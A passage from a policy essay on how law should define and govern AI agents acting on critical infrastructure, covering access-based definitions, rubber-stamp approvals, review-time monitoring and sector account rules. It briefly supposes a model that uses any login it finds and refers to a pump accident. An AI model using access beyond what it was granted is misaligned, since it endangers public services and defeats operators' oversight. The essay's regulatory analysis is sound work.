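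Another objection is that nobody knows how an agent will behave until people use it. This is a serious problem for a definition based on behaviour, but much less so for one based on access, which an operator can check before the agent starts work. Access can still be hard to list, though. IMDA points out that an agent which operates a computer and browser can do whatever a person could do there. The operator has to list what the logged-in user can open, because a list of the agent's own tools would show only "computer".

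A company could evade a numerical threshold. If the law applied only above ten unapproved physical changes a day, the company could bundle fifty adjustments into one command. The draft avoids numbers, but a company could still escape it by having an engineer click "approve" on everything. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that needs only one easy approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

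An approval should therefore count only if the engineer can see the change and has time to refuse it. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. If an engineer approves 300 changes a day at two seconds each, the log will record ten minutes of review. Few refusals could also mean that the agent is very good, so response time is the more useful sign of whether the engineer is checking the changes.

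Sector regulators also know their equipment better than any general legislature does. A water inspector can tell which pumps have relief valves and which district has only one main, so "could interrupt the service or make it unsafe" is fairly precise to that inspector, though vague to most people. This is a reason to let sector regulators explain the phrase for their own industries.

### Updating the sector rules instead

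A more modest reform would leave AI undefined and change the rules on accounts. Regulators could require each operator to give every automated user its own account, list what that account can change, and check the list before adding rights. The rule would cover AI agents, scripts and contractors' software. In the EU, the NIS2 directive already requires access control, so official guidance might be enough. US grid standards require companies to check account privileges every 15 months, and regulators could add a check at each new connection.

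Regulators could also sort tasks by danger. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, did this when it gave its own IT support tickets to an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. A water regulator could require a similar division, with any ticket that affects the pumps going to an engineer. That would have prevented the accident in Version B without a court having to decide what an agent is.

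For an operator that the sector rules already cover, this reform achieves nearly everything the draft does, and sooner. It does little about suppliers below the size thresholds, which would need a simpler version of the rule. It also places no duties on the provider. If a model tends to use any login it finds, the water, hospital and grid inspectors may each see one odd incident, and none of them can make the provider correct the model.

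The two approaches can be combined, with sector rules governing access to the equipment and a short general law binding providers of AI agents that can act through accounts their customers supply. The general law's definition would be about as broad as the 1999 definition of "electronic agent" and would cover most agents on the market. That breadth would be tolerable as long as the law required only access controls, published tests and follow-up on reported accidents. If a later legislature also required audits or licences, the provider of a calendar assistant would need them too, so the definition would have to be narrowed.
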